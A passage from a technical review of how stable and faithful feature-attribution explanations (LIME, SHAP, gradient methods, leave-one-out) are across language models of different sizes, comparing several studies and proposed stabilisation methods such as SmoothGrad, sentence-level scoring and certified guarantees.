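| Synonyms and back-translation | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |

The printed formula for the flip rate, which compares the *positions* of the top words instead of the words themselves, may be responsible for part of this. Suppose a text has *n* words, the top word is equally likely to be anywhere, and the program deletes *k* words at random. The probability that the top word survives and keeps its position is

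$$\frac{n-k}{n(k+1)}$$

For a 40-word text with four words deleted, this is 0.18, so the flip rate would be 82% even if every remaining word kept its exact score. The average over the three strengths and over texts of 20, 40 and 230 words, roughly the lengths in the three datasets, is also about 82%, and the encoders' actual rate was 83%. On this reading, the formula alone could produce nearly all of the encoders' flips under deletion.

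The decoders' rate of 20% is harder to explain if the program compared positions, since their top words would have to be near the start of the text most of the time. If the program compared words instead, 20% would be unsurprising, because the deletions remove the top word in about 12% of cases.

However, the decoders' top words could be at the start because ties go to the leftmost word. If a decoder is so confident that removing any single word leaves the reported probability unchanged, every score is zero and the first word ranks highest. The same would happen after almost any edit, so the attribution would look perfectly stable although it contains no information. Larger decoders may be this confident more often, which would lower their flip rates. The top-five overlap might not reveal the problem, because if every score is tied, the top five would be the first five words.

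The back-translation results are evidence against the reading that the program compared the top word's position. Back-translation can rewrite the whole text, so it should often move the top word, yet the encoders' flip rate was only about 3%. That rate is surprisingly low even if the program compared the words themselves, because a paraphrase will sometimes replace the top word. Perhaps many texts came back from German unchanged, and perhaps the program found few usable synonyms. In that case, a third of the 64,800 cases tested very little, and the average flip rates are too low for all six models.

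Both points come from reading the published formula, so neither is an established error. The researchers' program may have matched the words before comparing them, and exact ties may have been rare. To decide whether these are errors, it would help to know how often the first word of the text ranked first, and the flip rate after matching each word with its counterpart.

A much smaller experiment found lower stability for the same large Llama. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) applies a different explainer to ten prompts, adds one token to the end of each, and compares the sets of important tokens before and after. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.44 for Claude 2.1 and 0.62 for GPT-3.5. If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.45 means that they share about 62% of their tokens, while Zhang and colleagues' 0.894 means about 94%. Ten prompts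 are too few to rank the three models, but the gap between the two Llama results is a reason not to treat stability as a fixed property of a model, since the explainer, the prompts and how the important tokens are chosen all affect the number.

### Encoders that differ mainly in size

The cleanest comparison of encoder sizes is in Ritter's Oxford master's thesis, *Assessing the Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2022). Ritter used only the encoder half of T5, an encoder-decoder model, in four versions with 11, 20, 35 and 110 million parameters. Unlike Mersha and colleagues' five encoders, these versions had similar designs and the same pretraining data.

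Ritter first gave film reviews random labels and added the word "positive" or "negative" to the end of each review to match its label. The added word is the only useful clue, so a faithful attribution should rank it first. Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP ranked it first almost every time at all four model sizes, and LIME did so at all but the smallest. Plain gradients and input times gradient were little better than random rankings at most sizes. On two harder tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same three explainers did best at every size. Ritter concluded that model size had little effect on the quality of attributions.

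Ritter also ran a stability test, which comes closest to checking Mersha and colleagues' result. A program searched for small changes to the input's embeddings that would lower the scores of the top-ranked tokens. One version of the search also tried to keep the output probability the same, which is a better safeguard than checking that the label stays the same. He tested plain gradients, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients this way, and measured the share of top positions where the token changed.

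On the film reviews, the search changed roughly 40% or more of the top positions for every model and explainer. Ritter reports no trend with size, but the test used only 16 texts for each model and dataset, too few to detect a moderate trend. The top positions covered 15% of the tokens, which is a single position in a 13-token text. That position either changes or doesn't, so with 16 such texts a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 25 percentage points either way. The test also measured the worst case and altered embeddings rather than words.

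Architecture mattered much more than size. Ritter compared BERT, RoBERTa, the T5 encoder and the decoder GPT-2, all with 110 to 124 million parameters. For GPT-2, LIME and Kernel SHAP usually failed to rank the added word first, although Integrated Gradients did well. Attention weights ranked the added word last for GPT-2, probably because each token in a decoder can draw only on earlier ones, which favours words near the start. Even BERT and RoBERTa, which have almost the same design, differed by about 20 percentage points on one faithfulness test. These differences are a reason not to attribute the gap between Zhang and colleagues' encoders and decoders to size.

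Ritter fine-tuned only one model for each combination of architecture and dataset, and notes that the results may partly reflect how those runs turned out.

### Do larger encoders get better explanations?

An explanation that becomes less stable might still become more faithful or more plausible. Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues tested faithfulness and plausibility in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*. They used LIME to explain the predictions of four sizes of the encoder DeBERTaV3, from 22 to 304 million parameters, on 100 texts from each of three datasets. The task in MNLI and e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in CoS-e is to answer commonsense questions with five possible answers.

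Their faithfulness test, comprehensiveness, removes LIME's top 10%, 30% and 50% of words and measures how far the predicted label's probability falls. A bigger fall suggests that the prediction depended on those words. They measured plausibility by the Jaccard overlap between LIME's top words and the words people had marked.

| Model | Comprehensiveness, MNLI | e-SNLI | CoS-e | Agreement with people, e-SNLI | CoS-e |
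|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.785 | 0.726 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.233 |
| Small | 0.817 | 0.724 | 0.316 | 0.259 | 0.231 |
| Base | 0.796 | 0.764 | 0.356 | 0.254 | 0.235 |
| Large | 0.823 | 0.778 | 0.391 | 0.256 | 0.230 |

The largest model has the highest comprehensiveness on every dataset, but the increase is convincing only on CoS-e. The standard errors are about 0.02 to 0.03, so the difference of 0.038 on MNLI could easily be due to chance. Even the increase on CoS-e may not be due to better explanations. A probability can't fall by more than its starting value, so a model that starts at 0.6 can score higher than one that starts at 0.4. If the larger models were more confident in their answers, comprehensiveness would tend to rise even if LIME picked equally useful words for all of them.

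Heyen and colleagues themselves doubt the measure. When two sentences are unrelated, removing the important words usually leaves them unrelated, so the probability barely falls however good the explanation is. They found lower scores for such pairs and concluded that the measure depends on the task.

In Heyen and colleagues' study, LIME's agreement with people stayed flat or fell slightly as the models grew, but in Mersha and colleagues' study, it rose with model size on film reviews. Mersha and colleagues had experts rank the important words, while Heyen and colleagues compared unranked sets, and the studies also used different models and tasks. The effect of model size is therefore unsettled even for LIME's agreement with people.

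In his master's thesis, *Attribution Methods for Explaining Transformers*, Bartička (2023) found that the answer also depends on the explainer. The thesis covers seven models, four of them versions of BERT fine-tuned on short film reviews. He trained each model five times, so his averages are more reliable than results from a single run. The table shows how often the top-ranked word was the one human annotators rated as having the strongest sentiment. A random ranking scores about 0.06.

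| Explainer | Mini (11 million) | Small (29 million) | Medium (42 million) | Base (110 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 0.414 | 0.380 | 0.387 | 0.290 |
| SmoothGrad times input, 100 samples | 0.436 | 0.439 | 0.422 | 0.362 |
| Input times gradient | 0.196 | 0.210 | 0.160 | 0.118 |
| Kernel SHAP, 500 samples | 0.423 | 0.394 | 0.407 | 0.403 |

The three methods that use gradients did worst on the largest model, while Kernel SHAP stayed nearly flat. Size may not be the reason for the drop, because the largest model was also the only one that distinguishes capital from lowercase letters and the only one its developers hadn't trained to imitate a bigger model.

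Bartička suspected overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely, and tested this by training BERT-base for one to five passes through the data. The score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.340 after one pass to 0.242 after five, while Kernel SHAP's score hardly changed (0.413 and 0.406). Longer training can therefore harm gradient attributions in a model of the same size. But overfitting may not fully explain why BERT-base scored lower than the three smaller models, since it did so even after one pass.

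Bartička's results are also indirectly relevant to stability. For the three smaller models, Integrated Gradients did about as well with 20 steps as with 100, but for BERT-base the score rose from 0.251 to 0.290. More steps are needed when the gradient varies more along the path, which would fit the idea that larger encoders have more sharply curved outputs or noisier gradients. However, the need for extra steps may also come from overfitting, and Bartička didn't test whether editing the texts changed the attributions.

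### Why the results don't contradict one another

The table sets the studies side by side. Only the first three rows concern stability.

| Study | Models | Parameters | Explainers | Change to the text | Measure | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mersha and colleagues | Five encoders of different designs | 14.5–750 million | Six, including LIME, SHAP and LRP | Unspecified mix of word edits | Mean average difference (MAD) | Less stable |
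| Zhang and colleagues | Four decoders from two families | 7–70 billion | Leave-one-out | Typos, word edits and back-translation | Flip rate, top-five overlap | More stable |
| Ritter, stability test | T5 encoders | 11–110 million | Three gradient methods | Changes to embeddings, found by search | Share of top positions changed | No clear trend |
| Ritter, other tests | T5 encoders | 11–110 million | Seven | None, apart from removing words to test faithfulness | Faithfulness and plausibility | Little change |
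| Heyen and colleagues | DeBERTaV3 encoders | 22–304 million | LIME | None, apart from removing words to test faithfulness | Comprehensiveness, agreement with people | Higher comprehensiveness, flat agreement |
| Bartička | BERT encoders | 11–110 million | Gradient methods, Kernel SHAP and others | None | Agreement with annotated words | Worse for gradients, flat for Kernel SHAP |

Mersha and colleagues' largest encoder has about a tenth as many parameters as Zhang and colleagues' smallest decoder. Attributions could become less stable as encoders grow to 750 million parameters and more stable as decoders grow from 7 to 70 billion. Architecture could explain the difference, or stability could fall and then rise with size in both kinds of model. Neither study can show which is true, because neither compares encoders and decoders of the same size.

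The two studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models, because MAD depends on the size of the scores, while the flip rate depends only on which word ranks first. In this made-up example, the larger model has bigger scores, and its top-ranked word stands out more clearly.

| Word | Small model, before | Small model, after | Large model, before | Large model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
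| A | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The mean difference is 0.007 for the small model and 0.050 for the large one, so the large model looks about seven times less stable by this measure. But the top word changes only in the small model. The two measures still disagree after dividing by the total size of the scores, since the proportional change is 10% for the small model and 16% for the large one. If larger models tend to give one word a dominant score, both studies could be right about the measure each used.

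The two studies also differ in their explainers. Mersha and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out, and Zhang and colleagues tried LIME only on BERT, so no explainer was tested across model sizes in both studies. Ritter's test on T5 is the only other one that measured stability across encoder sizes, but it used 16 texts per model, too few to confirm or refute Mersha and colleagues' result.

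## Does a stable attribution describe the model correctly, and can stability be improved?

An explainer that gives every word the same score is perfectly stable but useless. A method can therefore make attributions more stable just by making them depend less on the text.

Attention weights in the encoder study come close to this case. For DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews, they had the best stability score of the six explainers but the lowest agreement with the experts' rankings, at 0.0653. They also scored lowest on contrastivity, Mersha and colleagues' measure of how much the attribution scores differ between classes. This is unsurprising, because raw attention weights are the same whichever class is being explained.

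Attention weights got near-perfect scores for consistency (0.9999 for every model and dataset), but this means little because of how the researchers measured consistency. They took two models trained from different random seeds and, across texts, correlated the distance between the models' attention weights with the distance between their explanations. When the attention weights are the explanation, the two distances are practically the same number.

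A faithful attribution can be implausible, so these results don't prove that attention weights are unfaithful. For the same model and reviews, LIME did well on both stability and agreement, while LRP did badly on both, so more stability does not always mean less agreement.

### Should the attribution have changed?

Ivankay and colleagues count it as a failure when replacing a few words with synonyms changes the attribution but not the model's confidence. On this view, similar texts with equal predictions should get similar explanations.

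The opposing view is that a model can reach the same output in different ways. If replacing "movie" with "film" makes a classifier rely more on the first "great" in a review and less on the second, a faithful attribution has to change, and a stability test would give the faithful explainer a lower score than one that missed the change.

For some explainers, the second view is true almost by definition. If a word's leave-one-out score changes, the model's response to removing that word has changed too. Similarly, a gradient gives the model's exact slope at one point. These scores can still mislead someone who reads them as the model's overall reliance on a word. With LIME and Kernel SHAP, however, noise in the explainer can change the scores even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

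The answer also depends on the definition of faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* distinguishes definitions that penalise only false positives from those that also penalise false negatives. Suppose a review contains "great" twice, either occurrence is enough to make it Positive, and an edit moves the whole score from the first occurrence to the second. Neither attribution has a false positive, because both occurrences can support the label, but each attribution leaves one out. The explainer is therefore unstable but still faithful under a definition that penalises only false positives.

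### How to tell who is right

One can settle individual cases by checking which attribution better predicts the model's behaviour on the *edited* text. Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares with other tests, is suitable for this:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

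For text, *I* can mark the words that the tester removes. The first term adds up these words' scores, and the square brackets contain the actual drop in the output. A lower value for the whole expression is better.

Suppose LIME gives the two "greats" in the nap review scores of 0.11 and 0.14 before the edit, and 0.16 and 0.09 after it. The tester removes each "great" from the edited review, one at a time. If the output drops by 0.15 and 0.10, the infidelity is 0.0001 for the new scores and 0.0016 for the old ones, so the change in scores was correct. If the output drops by 0.12 and 0.13, the two infidelities are reversed, and the change was an error.

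This test has weaknesses. Removing words produces texts unlike those the model saw in training. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, raises this concern about such tests in general. Which words the tester removes also favours some explainers. For example, leave-one-out gets a perfect score if the tester removes one word at a time.

Another approach is to plant the answer, so that the tester knows which words matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), hid a sentence with an invented password in a long irrelevant text and asked decoders for the password. They then calculated what percentage of the total score went to the hidden sentence, the question and the opening instructions. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

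| Explainer | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Input times gradient | 13.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 45.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

The first row shows the perfectly stable explainer. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and AT2 fits a linear model. ABO, the researchers' own method, learns how much extra attention to give each token to make the answer more likely, and uses those amounts as its scores.

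Much of the reported collapse in accuracy on long texts happens because small errors on thousands of irrelevant tokens add up. About 72 tokens are relevant at every length, while the number of irrelevant tokens grows from about 930 in a 1,000-token text to about 9,930 in a 10,000-token text. AT2 didn't get worse at telling the two apart. Its average score for relevant tokens was about three times its average for irrelevant ones at 1,000 tokens, and about eight times at 10,000.

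This experiment measures accuracy, not stability. It could test both if the researchers also edited the irrelevant text and checked whether the scores changed, since the answer shouldn't depend on that text. ABO might do worse on such a test because its results vary between runs, as the researchers acknowledge.

Accuracy and stability may also change differently with model size. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2025) planted one decisive example among ambiguous ones in a prompt. That example was generally harder to find with gradient-based attributions in larger models, whereas the Workday study found that larger decoders had more stable leave-one-out scores. The results don't conflict, because the explainers differ, but they are a reason not to treat the greater stability of larger decoders as evidence of better explanations.

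### The impossibility result

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it follows a given model's attribution scores, stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce, and complete if it orders every pair of features.

The proof assumes that for two correlated features, A and B, training can produce one model that scores A higher and another that scores B higher. A complete ranking must put one first, say A. If the ranking is stable, it also puts A first for the second model, which scores B higher, so it isn't faithful to that model.

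This result depends mostly on the assumption that models disagree, since one list can't match two models that rank the features differently. The paper also argues that disagreement is inevitable if the two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, in which case each ranks first half the time. Real features are often less interchangeable. In one set of loan data, three pairs of features had correlations of 0.50 to 0.86, but none of the pairs was unstable, because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more.

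The theorem concerns retrained models, so it doesn't limit how stable an explainer can be when someone fixes a typo in the input. It also takes the attribution scores as given, so it can't show whether they describe the model correctly.

The paper's small experiment on DistilBERT doesn't edit any text either. The researchers made ten variants of the model by adding random noise to its attention parameters, then ranked the tokens in ten sentences by how much attention they received. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% changed order in more than 10% of cases, and "not" and "bad" changed order in 40%. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model from five random seeds, only 14.5% of pairs changed order in more than 10% of cases, and the average rank correlation between models was 0.96. The noise was roughly twenty times as large as the changes from fine-tuning, so the 88% figure is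 weak evidence about ordinary retraining. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary.

The paper proposes averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. On one credit dataset, this reduced the flip rate for an unstable pair of features from 40% to 0%. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and the deployed model may behave differently.

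### Averaging away the noise

Taking more samples reduces explainer noise but can't remove real differences between attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one neural network trained on tumour measurements, and 11% of feature pairs had unstable rankings. Raising the number of background examples, which SHAP uses to fill in missing features, from 50 to 200 reduced this to 4% but took four times as much computation. Across 20 retrainings of the network, 87% of pairs were unstable. For text, the gains from more samples are well established on long reviews and reports, but the experiments didn't compare models that differ only in size.

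SmoothGrad averages the gradient over *n* noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}M(x+\epsilon_i),\qquad \epsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

For text, *x* is the list of token embeddings and *M* is the gradient. As SmoothGrad averages over more noisy copies of the input, the result approaches the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. If the output is a probability, then for any network this gradient can change by at most about 0.48/σ² per unit of distance between two inputs, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling σ divides this bound by four, so SmoothGrad directly limits the sharp curvature that might make larger encoders less stable.

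The ranking may improve less than this suggests, because doubling the noise also halves the limit on the gradient's size. With enough noise, the attribution hardly depends on the text. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the resulting local attributions as slightly less precise. The method also needs one gradient calculation per copy, and its output varies between runs unless the tester fixes the random seed.

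SmoothGrad can make attributions more accurate as well as smoother. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) used gradients to identify which source word each translated word came from. Plain gradients were extremely noisy for a transformer, and averaging them over 30 randomly perturbed copies of the input helped greatly. SmoothGrad had mixed results on edited texts in the tests by Yang and colleagues and by Marjanović and colleagues, and neither study isolated the effect of model size.

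Extreme values can distort an average, so *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) discards them before averaging. On an image classifier, this made the scores vary 2% to 6% less than SmoothGrad's, and the gain was smallest with the most noisy copies of the image. The same method stabilised another explainer, LEMNA, when the researchers replaced words with synonyms.

### Scoring sentences or passages

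A long review has hundreds of words but perhaps ten sentences. Ten sentences have only 1,024 subsets, so an explainer can try them all and calculate exact Shapley values.

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, compared SHAP scores for words and sentences on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, using BERT, RoBERTa and a distilled version of each. When they ran SHAP ten times on the same text, the median overlap between the top quarters of the rankings was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for words. Chance can't explain the difference, since the top quarters of two random rankings would overlap by about 14% for a long list of words and 18% for eight sentences.

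The improvement seems to come from having fewer scores to estimate. Sentence scores calculated by adding up word scores often varied more between runs than the word scores did.

Retraining the models gave less consistent results. Sentence rankings agreed better than word rankings for reviews and abstracts, but for Wikipedia articles they agreed worse in all four models. The results show less explainer noise, but they don't show greater stability under edits because the researchers didn't edit the texts. The texts were fairly long, but the researchers didn't compare model sizes.

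Scoring sentences also doesn't show which word mattered, and it is useless for a one-sentence tweet. In a separate test, people labelled film reviews with 87% accuracy without highlighting, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted words. On Wikipedia articles, the accuracies were 62%, 65% and 61%. The differences between sentences and words weren't statistically significant at the researchers' threshold. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) have since extended LIME and SHAP to score parts of long inputs for models that generate text.

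Long prompts often contain repeated information, such as several retrieved passages with the same fact. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a method called RISE to stop repetition from inflating the scores. It scores each passage *Cᵢ* by the information it provides about the output *T* that the other passages don't:

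$$\text{RISE}(C_i)=\frac{I(C_i;T\mid C_{\setminus i})}{\sum_j I(C_j;T\mid C_{\setminus j})+\varepsilon}$$

Here *I* is conditional mutual information, and ε again prevents division by zero. Sengupta and colleagues report that RISE was significantly more stable than older perturbation methods in tests with redundant prompts and retrieved passages. These tests are relevant to long contexts, but they don't show whether RISE helps more with larger models.

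The formula has a serious problem with exact copies. Suppose passage A provides 0.9 bits of unique information and passage B provides 0.1, so their scores are 90% and 10%. If someone adds a second copy of A, neither copy provides anything that the other doesn't, so both score zero and B gets 100%. The explanation changes even though the model received no new information. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that exact duplicates both score zero, but this contradicts their statement that adding a redundant passage leaves all existing scores unchanged.

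### Making the model smoother

If the instability comes from the network, a better approach may be to change the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) cites work by Dombrowski and colleagues suggesting that explanations become more robust when one replaces ReLU with Softplus:

$$\text{Softplus}(z)=\frac1\beta\ln\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

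Softplus rounds off ReLU's sharp corner, and its second derivative is at most β/4, so a smaller β gives a smoother curve. The evidence that this smoothing makes attributions more stable comes from images. It would help BERT less because BERT's usual activation function, GELU, is already smooth.

Another option is to penalise unstable attributions during training:

$$\text{loss}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert$$

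Here *y* is the correct label, *x′* is a slightly changed input, and λ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy. With gradient attributions, training is slower because it requires second derivatives. Training can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all the attribution scores while their ranking remains just as easy to change, so a fair test needs a rank measure as well as a score distance.

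*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) applies robustness training to text classifiers. Testing whether such training helps larger encoders in particular would require training small and large versions with and without it. Even if it worked, it would produce a new model with more stable explanations without changing the old model's explanations.

### Guarantees

Ordinary tests can miss a damaging edit, so some researchers try to prove that none exists within certain limits. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does this for images by adding random noise to the input many times and checking how consistently each pixel is marked as important. The guarantee covers all sufficiently small changes to the pixel values. It would be less useful for word embeddings, because even a good synonym's embedding may be farther from the original word's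 than the guarantee covers.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" in a different sense. They keep the top quarter of the tokens, mask the rest, and then restore up to *r* masked tokens at random. The stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same. To estimate it to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, one needs

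$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. An error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 runs of the model, regardless of its size or the length of the text, although each run costs more for a large model or a long text.

An earlier paper, *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), guarantees that the prediction never changes, but only for a smoothed classifier that averages predictions over randomly masked inputs. If the classifier keeps each token with a probability of 0.25, the guarantee covers at most two restored tokens, and the heavy masking reduces accuracy. Jin and colleagues found that milder masking generally improved the stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

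The only language model in the experiment was RoBERTa, and the texts were tweets, so the results don't cover larger encoders or long documents. The experiment also didn't clearly distinguish the explainers on text, even though one of them chose tokens at random. More importantly, the guarantee covers only the prediction, so the top-ranked words could still change completely after a typo.

In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) prove that when edits change the label, at least a certain number of the edited words must appear among the top-ranked words. Their classifier runs BERT on many random subsets of the words and takes a majority vote. By default, each subset contains 20% of the words, or about 46 words of a 230-word review. A word's score is proportional to how often BERT predicts the winning label when that word is present. The proof uses the fact that an attacker can change the vote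 only by changing BERT's prediction on many subsets that contain an edited word, which tends to raise the edited words' scores.

The method worked on long texts as well as short ones. On unattacked IMDB reviews, removing the top-ranked 10% of words changed the label in 60% of cases, compared with 30% for Shapley values. But the Shapley values were computed for a single BERT, not the ensemble, which puts them at a disadvantage. The scores take almost no extra computation once the ensemble has made its prediction, but that prediction takes 1,000 runs of BERT by default, and computing the guarantees took 10,000. Wang and Jia also applied the scores to the 7-billion-parameter decoder Vicuna, but they tested the guarantees only on BERT.
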